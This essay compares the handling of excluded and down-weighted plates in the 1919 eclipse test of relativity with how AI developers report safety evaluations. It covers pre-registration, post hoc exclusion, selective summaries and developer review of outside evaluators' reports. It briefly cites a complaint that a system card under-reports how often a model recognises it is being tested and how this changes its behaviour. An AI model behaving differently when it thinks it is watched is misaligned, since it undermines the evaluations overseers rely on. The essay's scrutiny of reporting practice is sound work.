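# Excluded and reweighted plates in the 1919 eclipse test of relativity as a precedent for reporting AI safety evaluations

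## The 1919 eclipse test and selective reporting of AI safety evaluations

On 29 May 1919, two British expeditions, one in northern Brazil and one on an island off West Africa, photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun to find out whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight and by how much. On 6 November, at a joint meeting of the Royal Society and the Royal Astronomical Society in London, the astronomers announced that it does, by about the amount Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted. The announcement, which made Einstein famous, relied on data from two of the three telescopes. The third had shown roughly half the predicted bending, and the astronomers gave its result almost no weight. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, notes that the episode now sometimes serves as a prime example of experimenters fitting their data to the result they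 expected.

Companies that build AI models face a similar problem. They test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. Some results look spoiled or odd, and someone has to decide which ones count and what to tell readers about the rest.

### Three predictions and three telescopes

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920), the expeditions' official account, set out three possibilities. Gravity might have no effect on light, so stars near the Sun would appear in their usual places. Light might instead fall towards the Sun as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, so a star seen at the Sun's edge, or limb, would appear 0.87 arcseconds further out than usual (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Or general relativity might be right, in which case the Sun's mass also curves the space that the light crosses,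 and the shift doubles to 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein had arrived at the smaller figure in 1911, before he finished the theory. Eddington and Dyson called it the Newtonian value, and Kennefick thinks the label is fair because the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar number in 1804 using Newtonian physics alone. The two figures are also called the half deflection and the full deflection.

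Under either theory, the shift is inversely proportional to distance from the Sun's centre, so a star two solar radii from the centre shifts half as far as a star at the limb. Astronomers therefore needed stars that appear very close to the Sun, which daylight hides except during a total eclipse. No other nearby body bends light enough, since even Jupiter bends it by at most 0.017 arcseconds. To measure the deflection, astronomers compare the eclipse photograph with one of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun is elsewhere in the sky and the stars appear in their undisturbed positions.

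Cloud and war had ruined several earlier attempts, and preliminary figures from an American expedition in 1918 were too rough to choose between the three possibilities. The 1919 eclipse looked more promising because the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster with unusually many bright stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal and director of the Royal Greenwich Observatory, pointed this out in 1917, and the national eclipse committee applied for £1,100 to fund the expeditions. The war ended just in time for them to go ahead, and both parties sailed from Liverpool on 8 March 1919.

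Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, two of Dyson's Greenwich staff, went to Sobral in Brazil. Their main instrument was an astrographic telescope, a type built for wide-field photographic surveys of the sky, and they took a borrowed 4-inch lens as a backup. Arthur Eddington, who directed the Cambridge observatory, went to the island of Principe with a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, and an astrographic lens from Oxford. Dyson stayed in England and directed the analysis of the Sobral plates (glass photographic negatives), while Eddington measured the plates from Principe.

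At Sobral the sky around the Sun cleared shortly before totality. At Principe cloud covered the Sun for most of it, and only two of Eddington's sixteen plates showed enough stars to be of use. Dyson and colleagues published these results, each converted to the shift of a star at the limb:

| Telescope | Eclipse plates behind the figure | Deflection (arcseconds) | Probable error | Weight in the conclusions |
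|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 of 8 | 1.98 | 0.12 | the greatest |
| Principe astrographic | 2 of 16 | 1.61 | 0.30 | much less |
| Sobral astrographic | 16 of 19 | 0.93 | none stated | "not much" |

The probable error was the usual error range of the period, and astronomers expected half of all results to fall inside it.

Dyson's team decided how little weight to give the Sobral astrographic's result only after they knew that it disagreed with the others. Critics, beginning with the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour in 1980, take this as a sign of bias. Defenders such as Kennefick, and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, hold that the instrument was faulty and the decision sound.

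### Safety evaluations and the people who run them

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can, or will, do something dangerous, and the two questions call for different tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations that bear on chemical and biological weapons, deals with capability, such as whether the model could give a novice expert-level advice on laboratory technique. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for tests of propensity, meaning whether the model does the right thing when it receives a particular request. The procedure is much the same for both. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, record what it does on each attempt (called a run), grade the runs and combine the grades into a score.

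The biochemist Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and that readers should treat them as such. An evaluation records behaviour under specific conditions, often using one task as a stand-in for another. A model's ability to spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol, for example, is not direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The 1919 eclipse astronomers also relied on indirect evidence, measuring the positions of star images on photographic plates and inferring the bending of light from them.

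Developers run many of these tests themselves, but some government institutes and outside organisations also run their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, along with SecureBio and Accenture. Developers can sometimes edit or block what outside evaluators publish. METR (2026) took no payment for testing the model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the researchers changed none of their conclusions, but readers can judge such an arrangement only if someone discloses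 it.

Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that reports a model's evaluations at release. A typical example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which opens with a summary of a few pages and covers biological and chemical risk, hacking, the automation of AI research, harmful requests and the model's conduct when it acts on a computer by itself. Many models are released without any such document. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests without publishing them.

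A developer has an interest in the results of its own safety tests. Anthropic writes that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, so a bad score can mean delay or expense. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes both honest and self-serving mistakes more likely. Dyson, by contrast, had no product that depended on the eclipse result. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, since some details of a weapons-related test would help the people it is meant to guard against. Outsiders therefore have difficulty telling whether a developer omitted something for a legitimate reason or out of self-interest.

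### Leaving results out, and deciding when

Exclusion means leaving a collected result out of the calculation. One of Eddington's Principe plates, labelled U, lacked a star he needed. He still calculated a deflection from it, 2.90 arcseconds with a probable error of 0.87, but judged the result practically worthless. He printed the number and did not use it after that. An AI developer does the equivalent by dropping the runs in which the testing software crashed.

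Down-weighting means keeping a result but letting it count for less in the conclusion. The closing section of the 1920 account gives the Sobral astrographic figure, 0.93, beside the other two, with the remark that it does not carry much weight. Later writers tend to blur the distinction between down-weighting and exclusion. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody write that the astronomers "discarded" these plates, and *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) calls them "worthless". In practice, a weight close to zero has much the same effect on the conclusion as exclusion, but readers still have the number and can disagree about the weight. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, AI developers must likewise disclose when an evaluation is not central to the safety judgement.

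A decision is post hoc if someone makes it after the results are known. For example, a developer acts post hoc if it compares a model's score with and without the crashed runs and then decides to exclude them. In the eclipse test, the observers suspected a problem before anyone measured the plates, but the decision about how to treat them came afterward. At three in the morning on 30 May, the night after the eclipse, the Sobral observers developed four of the astrographic plates, found them badly out of focus and wrote that they doubted much could be got from them. By Kennefick's reconstruction, the Greenwich staff measured these plates first and got a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds. They then measured the sharper 4-inch plates, found that the two instruments disagreed profoundly, and had to choose between them.

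Pre-registration is the usual remedy. Before seeing any results, researchers file their hypotheses, method of analysis and exclusion rules with a third party that dates the record. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer who registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. If the model then scores 65, the developer cannot quietly raise the threshold to 70. A plan that the researcher never records gives much weaker protection. We know from Eddington's own published account that he had intended to work out the scale of his plates (how much sky a millimetre covers) from the eclipse photographs themselves, and that he changed his mind when clouds left him with so few stars.

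### Three things "selective reporting" can mean

The phrase covers acts that have little in common beyond the fact that something is missing.

A researcher can drop data without disclosing it. A developer could run an evaluation ten times, discard the three most alarming results and publish the average of the other seven without mentioning the rest. Readers could not detect this from the document. McCaslin and colleagues cite a warning from another industry, the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Earman and Glymour accuse Eddington of something close to this when they write that he "suppressed reference to the negative Sobral results". He may have done so elsewhere, but the account he signed with Dyson and Davidson includes the negative result.

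A researcher can also drop or discount data openly, as the astronomers did in their published account of the eclipse. The account lists the deflection from each measured astrographic plate and gives the reason for distrusting them all. Earman and Glymour based their 1980 argument on a re-analysis of the published data, which would have been impossible if the astronomers had withheld the bad plates. Publishing the data did not justify the decision to discount it, but it allowed others to challenge that decision.

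Finally, a researcher can report everything in the body of a document but summarise only part of it. Every summary leaves something out, and the omission matters if seeing the missing part would change a reader's mind. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card includes unflattering findings, such as that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in one set of tests. The body of the eclipse account gives a second value for the Sobral astrographic, 1.52 arcseconds, based on the assumption that the telescope blurred the stars without changing the scale of the plates. The concluding section mentions only 0.93, which makes the evidence look worse for Einstein than the full text does.

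Real complaints about AI developers often fall between these. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming for biological risk, in which testers probe a model freely for dangerous answers, but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests. Another post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card does not fully disclose how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and gives little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. The incomplete disclosure may be selective reporting, but the estimate may be missing only because nobody made the measurement.

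The astronomers in 1919 chose their exclusions late and disclosed them, and the theory they favoured has held up ever since. That success is weak evidence that the exclusions were sound, because a biased selection can also lead to a true answer. It is also of limited help in judging AI safety evaluations when the developer chose the exclusions after seeing the scores, because readers have to judge the selection before anyone knows how the model will behave in the world.

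## How a photographic plate became a deflection value

On a plate from one of the astrographic telescopes, a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds moves a star's image by about 0.03 millimetres, according to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (Lemos, 2019), and the image of a star three solar radii from the Sun's centre, a more realistic case, moves by about 0.01 millimetres. Astronomers were used to measuring shifts this small. Dyson told the Royal Astronomical Society in December 1919 that they were easy to measure on good photographs. In 1921, according to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, he added that the eclipse shifts were ten times as large as the ones astronomers used to find the distances of stars. But several other things also move star images by hundredths of a millimetre, so the astronomers had to work out how much of each shift was due to the Sun's gravity.

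### Comparing the plates

The eclipse reached Sobral at about nine in the morning. The Sun drifts about one degree a day against the stars, so by July the stars photographed around the eclipsed Sun stood at a similar height in a dark sky before dawn. Crommelin and Davidson left their telescopes in position, spent a month in Fortaleza, and returned to take the night-time comparison plates between 11 and 18 July.

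Each telescope lay fixed and horizontal, and a clockwork mirror called a coelostat turned with the sky and reflected starlight into it. Test photographs before the eclipse had shown that the astrographic telescope's mirror distorted the star images. The observers therefore waited until July to take comparison plates with the same mirror. Those plates ought to have the same distortion, which would then cancel out in the comparison.

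On Principe the eclipse came just after two in the afternoon, and Lemos puts the equivalent wait at about four months. Instead of staying, Eddington relied on plates of the star field that F. A. Bellamy had taken through the same lens at Oxford in January and February, before the expedition sailed.

Back in England, the measurers had to find how far each star's position differed between the eclipse plates and the July plates. The 4-inch telescope's plates were too big to compare directly in the Greenwich micrometer, which measures tiny distances by turning a fine screw. The observers had therefore photographed the star field once through the back of the glass, which produced a mirror image. Davidson and a Greenwich colleague, Herbert Furner, laid this "scale plate" film to film on each eclipse plate and each July plate. Every star then appeared as a close pair of images, at most a third of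 a millimetre apart, and they measured the gap in right ascension (east–west on the sky) and in declination (north–south). They turned the plates through 180 degrees and measured again. Because they used the same scale plate throughout, its errors cancelled when they subtracted the July gaps from the eclipse gaps.

The other two sets were simpler to handle. The astrographic plates from Sobral were small enough for Greenwich to compare directly with the July plates. The mirror at Principe had reversed the images, while Bellamy's telescope at Oxford had no mirror, so Eddington could lay the Principe and Oxford plates film to film.

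### The plate constants

Dyson and colleagues wrote each star's shift as a sum of terms, with one equation for each direction:

Dx = ax + by + c + αE_x

Dy = dx + ey + f + αE_y

Dx and Dy are the measured shifts in right ascension and declination, and x and y give the star's position on the plate. The plate constants, a to f, account for differences between two photographs of the same stars that are not caused by gravity.

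| Unknown | What it stands for | How it moves the star images |
|---|---|---|
| c, f | The plates do not lie exactly centre on centre | All by the same amount |
| b, d | One plate is slightly turned against the other | Sideways, more at greater distances from the centre |
| a, e | The plates differ in scale | Outwards or inwards, more at greater distances from the centre |
| α | The Sun deflects the light | Away from the Sun, most for the nearest stars |

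The astronomers could calculate E_x and E_y in advance because the deflection falls off in inverse proportion to distance from the Sun's centre, which determines how the shifts of different stars should compare. Only the overall size of the deflection, α, remained to be found. They measured distances in units of 50 arcminutes (an arcminute is 60 arcseconds), so α is the deflection of a star 50 arcminutes from the Sun's centre, or a little over three solar radii.

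Part of the scale and orientation terms also comes from theory. The Earth's atmosphere bends starlight by an amount that depends on the star's height above the horizon, which slightly squeezes the photographed field. The Earth's motion also shifts the apparent positions of stars, an effect called aberration, and the Earth was moving in a different direction in July than in May. Both effects can be calculated from the date and time of each exposure, but a change in the telescope cannot.

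The method worked well on the 4-inch plates. Seven stars gave seven equations in each direction for four unknowns. Because every measurement contains some error, no set of values satisfies all seven equations exactly, so the Greenwich team solved for the values that fit best overall. In revolutions of the micrometer screw, α came to 0.105 from right ascension and 0.098 from declination. The team gave the declination result twice the weight and arrived at 0.100. One revolution was 6.25 arcseconds, so a star 50 arcminutes from the Sun's centre had shifted by 0.625 arcseconds. The Sun's radius that day was 15.8 arcminutes, so multiplying by 50/15.8 gives the deflection at the limb, 1.98 arcseconds. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody refitted the published measurements with a modern computer and got 1.99 arcseconds.

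### Why scale is hard to separate from deflection

Deflection and a change of scale both move star images outwards from the middle of the plate, where the Sun is. A change of scale moves an image by an amount proportional to its distance r from the centre, while the Sun's gravity moves it by an amount proportional to 1/r. With many sharp images at different distances, an astronomer can determine the scale from the outer stars and attribute any extra shift in the inner stars to deflection. With only a handful of stars, the two effects are hard to separate, because a little more scale change and a little less deflection will fit the measurements almost as well.

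A small change in focal length can move a star's image by more than the predicted deflection. The astrographic telescopes had a focal length of 3.43 metres. If that length grows by one millimetre, the image of a star 50 arcminutes from the centre moves outwards by almost 0.9 arcseconds. General relativity predicts a deflection of 0.55 arcseconds there.

Eddington quantified how much an unknown plate scale weakened the measurement. On Einstein's theory, the largest relative shift among his stars was 1.2 arcseconds if he knew the scale independently, but the usable part fell to 0.67 arcseconds if the same plates also had to supply the scale. Telling the full deflection from the half deflection meant detecting half of those amounts, or about 0.6 and 0.3 arcseconds. By his calculation, five stars with a known scale carried over 50 percent more weight than twelve stars without one.

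The plates from the astrographic telescope at Sobral showed twelve stars, but the images were so poor that the Greenwich team measured them only in declination. This gave up half of the information about the stars' positions, because they thought the right ascensions would carry little weight. (One passage in Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) says right ascension, but the 1920 account explicitly says declination. So does an email the paper quotes from Andrew Murray, the Greenwich astronomer behind a remeasurement of the plates published in 1979.) If the team had to choose one coordinate, declination was the sensible choice. The two measurable bright stars nearest the Sun, a pair in Taurus, lay almost due north of it, and on Einstein's theory one of them should move 0.87 arcseconds in declination and only 0.12 in right ascension. But a change of scale stretches a plate in both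 directions, so, as Murray points out, the discarded right ascensions contained a good deal of information about scale, even if they contained little about deflection.

### One measurement, two deflections

The team first solved for scale, orientation and deflection together on each Sobral astrographic plate, using all the stars they could measure. The results varied widely, with the scale term e ranging from 0.000 to 0.166 revolutions and the deflection at the limb from 0.00 to 1.91 arcseconds. When they compared eclipse plate 7 with two different July plates, they got scale terms of 0.119 and 0.166, and zero deflection both times. The averages over the whole set were 0.082 revolutions for e and 0.86 arcseconds for the deflection.

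They then tried something more economical, using only the five brightest stars, whose images were the most alike. The Taurus pair lay between one star to the south, on the far side of the Sun, and two others further north. So the team asked how far the pair had moved northwards compared with the average of the stars on either side. Taking that difference removes the offset f completely and nearly removes the orientation term d. It reduces the scale term without getting rid of it. On a typical plate, what remains is α + 0.240e on one side of the equation and a measured number on the other. (One plate lacked one of the stars and had a slightly different coefficient.) The average over the sixteen plates was:

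α + 0.243e = 0.0435 revolutions

This single equation has two unknowns, so finding the deflection requires a value for e. Dyson and colleagues give the deflection for two values of e.

| Step | Scale from the eclipse plates | Scale from refraction and aberration only |
|---|---|---|
| Scale term e (revolutions) | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| α = 0.0435 − 0.243e (revolutions) | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| Times 12.3, the arcseconds in one revolution | 0.295 | 0.480 |
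| Times 50/15.8, to reach the limb (arcseconds) | 0.93 | 1.52 |

Both columns use the same measured quantity, but changing the value of e shifts the telescope's result from one that supports the half deflection to one much closer to the full deflection.

Choosing 0.082 means believing that the telescope changed between May and July by more than refraction and aberration can explain. The excess corresponds to just under a millimetre of focal length. A change of that size is possible, since the eclipse images were visibly out of focus and the July ones were not. The alternative, 0.020, requires that the Sun's heat on the mirror smeared the images without changing their spacing. Dyson and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to say which had happened, and they could not determine it from these measurements.

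The larger value is also weak because it came from the all-star solution, which relied on the same blurred plates and the same single coordinate, where scale and deflection were hard to separate. If that solution attributed too much of the outward shift to scale, using its value of e in the five-star equation would repeat the mistake. The two calculations agree closely, at 0.86 and 0.93, but they are not independent, so their agreement is poor evidence that the scale was right. A third calculation, which fitted the five stars separately on each plate, gave 0.99, but it also had to find the scale from declinations alone.

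There may also be no single value of e that fits all sixteen plates. On the first twelve, the measured side of the equation averages 0.049 revolutions, and on the last four, numbered 15 to 18, it averages 0.027. Dyson and colleagues remarked only that the later values were "somewhat smaller". Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody treat the drop as statistically significant and conclude that the observing system changed during the eclipse. If they are right, the average combines plates taken with the telescope in at least two states.

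Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody recomputed the five-star result and got 0.95 arcseconds, so none of this was an arithmetical error. The astronomers' figures varied slightly between presentations. They were 0.98 and 1.40 at the joint meeting in November 1919, according to Lemos, then 0.93 and 1.52 in the published account, and 0.90 and 1.56 in a 1921 article by Dyson. In every version, the choice of scale alone changes the result by more than 0.4 arcseconds, while the two theories' predictions differ by 0.88.

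### Eddington's scale

Eddington's two usable plates showed five stars each. Five stars give five equations in each direction, and solving for the scale along with the other unknowns would have used four of them, leaving only one to check the answer against. He therefore needed another source for the scale, and he had a separate set of photographs that could provide it.

Eddington used check plates to guard against hidden errors, and they served that purpose. Bellamy at Oxford and Eddington on Principe had both photographed a field of stars around Arcturus, far from the Sun, with the same lens. The Sun could not have deflected those stars, so any difference between the two sets had to come from the equipment or the conditions. One bright check star, in much the same position on its plate as the Taurus pair on the eclipse plates, was only 0.13 arcseconds from its expected position in declination,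 while the displacement Eddington was looking for was about one arcsecond.

He also used the check plates to correct for scale. He compared five pairs and found that the Principe photographs had a slightly larger scale than the Oxford ones, as if the focus had been set 1.2 millimetres further out. He put this down mostly to the lens, whose focal length grew in the tropical heat. He then assumed that the same difference applied to the eclipse plates and subtracted it from the measured shifts, which left the offset, the orientation and the deflection.

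He used the right ascensions to find the orientation, but first he had to subtract an assumed deflection from them because he did not yet know its true size. He chose three-quarters of Einstein's value, midway between the half and the full deflection, to "deal fairly between the two hypotheses". He then solved for α from the declinations. He compared each eclipse plate with two Oxford plates, which gave 1.94 and 1.44 for one eclipse plate and 1.55 and 1.67 for the other. The mean is 1.65, and a small correction for the three-quarters assumption reduced it to 1.61.

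The result depends heavily on the check plates. In the units Eddington used (hundred-thousandths), the scale difference in declination averaged 37.3, but the five pairs ranged from 31.4 to 45.0. He calculated that an error of 10 units would change the deflection by 0.68 arcseconds. The highest of the five values would have given a deflection of about 1.09 arcseconds, and the lowest about 2.01. Using an extreme value instead of the average would require a reason, and Eddington included the uncertainty of the average in his probable error. Still, the variation in measurements of stars unrelated to the eclipse was enough to move the deflection from near the Newtonian prediction to well above Einstein's.

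Before the eclipse, Eddington had thought that taking the scale from another field "seemed too risky a proceeding" and that other astronomers would trust a self-contained result more. He changed his mind after seeing the plates, but it is less clear whether he had also seen a deflection by then. His notebook entry for 3 June, which Lemos quotes, records both that the clouds had forced him to treat the measures differently from what he intended and that the one plate he had measured agreed with Einstein, but it does not establish which came first. In his favour, he could have found the reason he gave for the change by counting the stars, without calculating anything.

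Eddington also revised the scale later. His first results relied on three check plates from 16 May. Around the end of September he measured most of the later check plates, and by Kennefick's reading of the letters he had already heard by then that the Sobral astrographic telescope had given a low figure. He told Dyson on 3 October that he had worried about being "rash in adopting my scale from few measures". The revision lowered his deflection by 0.4 arcseconds, mainly because he now allowed the scale to differ between the two directions and recalculated the effects of refraction and aberration. His result fell from about 2.0, above Einstein's prediction of 1.75, to 1.61, below it. It is hard to see this as a push in Einstein's favour, although the new figure is closer to the prediction.

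The method depends on the scale having been the same on the cloudy afternoon of the eclipse as on the nights when Eddington photographed Arcturus. He argued that the weather had kept it the same. The temperature on Principe varied by no more than about 4 degrees Fahrenheit during his stay, all the plates he used were taken within a degree of each other, and the clouds that ruined most of his photographs had also kept the Sun off the mirror. He accepted that the method might not work as well at other eclipses.

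So the astronomers treated two similar telescopes by different rules. For Principe they used an outside scale and assumed that daylight had not altered it. For the Sobral astrographic they calculated the scale from the eclipse plates themselves, which gave a deflection of 0.93. If they had assumed for Sobral, as Eddington did for Principe, that only calculable effects had changed the scale, they would have reported 1.52, close to his 1.61. Kennefick suspects that Dyson's team privately came to think 1.52 was the more likely value. He points out that Crommelin included it in a one-page summary for *Nature*, although the full account, over forty pages long, gives it only two sentences.

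The different treatment is still defensible. The Sobral telescope had plainly gone out of focus in the heat and Eddington's had not, so it was much safer to assume a steady scale on Principe. Check plates would not have corrected the Sobral result either, because photographs taken at night could not show how the Sun had affected the mirror during the day. The Sobral observers did take a few check plates near Arcturus, but never used them.

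Greenwich adopted Eddington's approach soon afterwards. Before the next suitable eclipse, in 1922, Davidson argued in print for measuring the scale independently, because the bright stars would be further from the Sun and their deflections would differ less. He acknowledged the objection that conditions differ between day and night. To address it, he proposed swinging the telescope to a second field of stars during totality to take the check plates, a method many later expeditions followed.

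## Which plates were dropped, when, and for what reason

The two expeditions exposed 43 plates during the eclipse. The astronomers based their conclusion on two figures, which came from nine of the plates. Another 16 gave the low Sobral figure, which the astronomers printed but discounted, and the remaining 18 did not contribute to any figure they used. The inventory below follows the account by Dyson and colleagues, in which the Sobral plates have numbers and the Principe plates have letters from K to Z.

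| Plates | Taken | Used | Stated reason for leaving out or discounting | Reason on record before measurement? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 8 | 7 | Cloud hid the stars on number 6 | Nothing to measure | Yes |
| Sobral astrographic, 1–12 and 15–18 | 16 | 16, with little weight | The Sun's heat spoiled the focus | The doubt, yes; the decision, no | Yes, plate by plate |
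| Sobral astrographic, 13, 14 and 19 | 3 | 0 | None, but they show few stars | No | Exposure details only |
| Principe K–S | 9 | 0 | Cloud hid the stars | Nothing to measure | Yes |
| Principe T and V | 2 | 0 | Star 5 missing | No dated record | The reason, but no measurements |
| Principe U | 1 | 0 | Star 5 missing, very large error | No dated record | Yes, in full |
| Principe W and X | 2 | 2 | – | – | Yes, in full |
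| Principe Y and Z | 2 | 0 | Faint images, "hopelessly discordant" measurements | No | The reason, but no measurements |

A plate's exclusion is easier to trust if the reason for it would have applied whatever the plate showed, and if readers have the numbers to redo the analysis with the plate included.

### Cloud and missing stars

Ten of the 18 unused plates show no stars, so nobody could have been selective with them. (Eddington told the November meeting that his first ten plates were blank, but the printed list has nine.) At Sobral, Crommelin and Davidson reported thin cloud over the Sun for about a minute near the middle of totality, and the clock times support cloud as the explanation. The 4-inch exposure that failed, number 6, began 3 minutes 16 seconds into totality. The exposures for astrographic plates 13 and 14, which are missing from the table of results, began 2 and 17 seconds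 after that.

Dyson and colleagues omit those two plates and number 19 without comment. They list 19 exposures, mention that all but these three show seven stars, and then print results for 16. The obvious reason is that the three plates show too few stars, but this cannot have been a strict rule, because Dyson and colleagues kept number 15 with only six stars measured. They also never explain why number 19, the last exposure of the series, came out so poorly. Nothing suggests that the three plates would have changed the result, but a reader who wanted to check would have had to ask Greenwich for them.

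Eddington left out two of the Principe plates, T and V, because they do not show the star numbered 5 on the astronomers' chart. The cloud had thinned late in totality, and the last seven plates, T to Z, all show the bright Taurus pair near the Sun. Eddington needed star 5, on the opposite side of the Sun from the pair, to measure the pair against. Einstein's theory predicts that the gap between star 5 and one of the pair should change by 1.2 arcseconds in declination. With star 11 as a substitute, the predicted change falls to 0.8 arcseconds, and any error in the plate's orientation affects the result much more. Star 5 was also used to fix that orientation.

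This is about as good a reason as an astronomer could have, because it depends on where the stars lie, which Eddington knew before he left England, and would have held whichever theory the plates favoured. He could have written it down as a rule in advance but, as far as the printed account shows, he did not. He also published no measurements from the two plates.

### What Eddington measured and left out

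Eddington did measure plate U, which also lacks star 5, and he printed every step of the calculation. He called the resulting deflection of 2.90 arcseconds practically worthless, partly because of the missing star. He found the other reason only after doing the work, when the stars on U fitted the calculated pattern less well than those on his better plates and one of the Taurus pair was unduly faint. He estimated that U would have deserved half the weight of W or X if its images had been as good, and that a quarter was closer once he allowed for systematic error (error that pushes every measurement the same way), but he gave it no weight.

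Eddington printed the numbers, so anyone can recalculate the Principe result with plate U included. If plates W and X get full weight and U gets a quarter, the result rises from 1.61 to about 1.75 arcseconds, which is Einstein's prediction. Excluding U therefore moved Eddington's result away from the theory he believed in.

Eddington may have had a higher opinion of plate U at first. On 21 June, aboard ship on the way home, he wrote to his mother that one good plate agreed with Einstein, adding "I think I have got a little confirmation from a second plate". *Not Only Because of Theory* quotes the letter without identifying either plate. The good one must be X, which he measured on the island. The second cannot be W, because he brought W home undeveloped (his supply of ice had failed, and plates of that brand did not develop well in the heat). The only other eclipse plate that the 1920 account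 definitely records as measured on Principe is U. If U was the second plate, Eddington thought in June that it gave a little confirmation but had rejected it by October.

Plates Y and Z are more troubling. Both show star 5, so four of the sixteen Principe plates had the stars that Eddington said he needed. He used two of them and measured the other two, Y and Z, but found their faint, diffused images "hopelessly discordant". He meant that the measurements of different stars were so inconsistent that no deflection, large or small, would fit them. He therefore rejected the plates because of their measurements, but for a reason that does not favour one theory over another, and poor images were to be expected from exposures of only two seconds through cloud. However, he printed no figures for either plate, so readers have to take his word for the discordance. They can no longer check it, since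 the Principe plates appear to be lost.

The published account at least mentions Y and Z. At the November meeting, Eddington said of his later plates that "two showed five stars each, from which a result could be obtained". That is true of W and X, but U and Z also show five stars and Y shows six. His listeners would naturally have concluded that only two plates showed enough stars to attempt a result.

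### Plates taken at night

The record is less complete for the night plates, which were compared with the eclipse plates. For Sobral, Dyson and colleagues list every July exposure: 17 plates with the astrographic telescope and eight with the 4-inch. They measured about half of the astrographic plates and used all but one of the 4-inch plates, but they do not explain either selection.

With the blurred astrographic telescope, the measured deflection could depend heavily on which July plate the Greenwich team used for comparison. The team compared eclipse plate 12 with two different July plates and got 1.91 arcseconds from one and 0.74 from the other, so the same photograph could support either Einstein's value or the Newtonian one. They printed both results. For 14 of the 16 plates, however, they made only one comparison, so a reader cannot tell what another July plate would have given.

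The published list of night plates for Principe is deliberately incomplete. According to a note above it, the list contains all the eclipse plates but, of the Oxford plates and the check plates, only the exposures that Eddington used. The one omission he describes is that of the three check plates of 16 May, the source of his provisional scale, which he replaced because he had altered the tilt of the apparatus the next day. That reason dates from before the eclipse and has nothing to do with the deflection. But he did not print the old measurements, and the account does not show how many other check plates he took and set aside.

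### From the field note to the decision

The astronomers had doubts about the Sobral astrographic telescope before they sailed. Crommelin (1919) wrote in *Results of the Total Solar Eclipse of May 29* that they had realised a coelostat mirror was scarcely suitable for such precise work, but that the war had prevented them from building anything better. This objection applied to all three telescopes, but the large mirror at Sobral also distorted the star images and made them swing back and forth about every thirty seconds. The observers shortened their exposures, hoping that some would capture the images when they were still.

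The focus was good on the night of 27 May, but the first four plates came out badly blurred. In the note headed "May 30, 3 a.m.", the writer blamed the mirror, which he thought had expanded unevenly in the Sun's heat, and ended, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." Crispino and Kennefick (2019), in *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*, attribute the remark to Davidson's diary and point out that he operated this telescope during the eclipse.

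Part of the note must be slightly later than the date in its heading, because it mentions that the observers checked the focusing scale "next day" and found that it had not moved. They still wrote it three months before anyone measured the plates, when nobody could have known which theory the telescope's results would support. The astronomers published the note only after making their decision, but there is other evidence of an early doubt. According to *Not Only Because of Theory*, Dyson reported the problem to the Royal Astronomical Society at its June meeting.

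The note expresses a doubt but doesn't specify how bad the images would have to be before the astronomers ignored them, or what they would use instead. The observers did not act as if they had given up on the telescope. When they returned to Sobral in July, they exposed more than twice as many comparison plates with it as with the 4-inch. They also found that the telescope had come back into focus although nobody had adjusted it, which strengthened the case that the Sun had caused the trouble.

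The Sobral plates reached Greenwich on 25 August. Eddington had measured plate W at Cambridge two or three days earlier, so he had measured both of his usable eclipse plates before anyone could have told him a Sobral result. The first surviving Greenwich data sheet, headed "Astro No. 1", is dated 2 September. Davidson and Furner worked through the astrographic plates that month and then turned to the 4-inch plates.

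By 3 October Eddington had received the 4-inch result in a letter from Dyson, and he replied that he was glad of it "not only because of theory". He wrote that his own plates had been worrying him, because he could find no way to make them agree with the half deflection. *Not Only Because of Theory* infers from this that he already knew the low astrographic figure but not the 4-inch figure, and that he took no part in measuring either set of plates.

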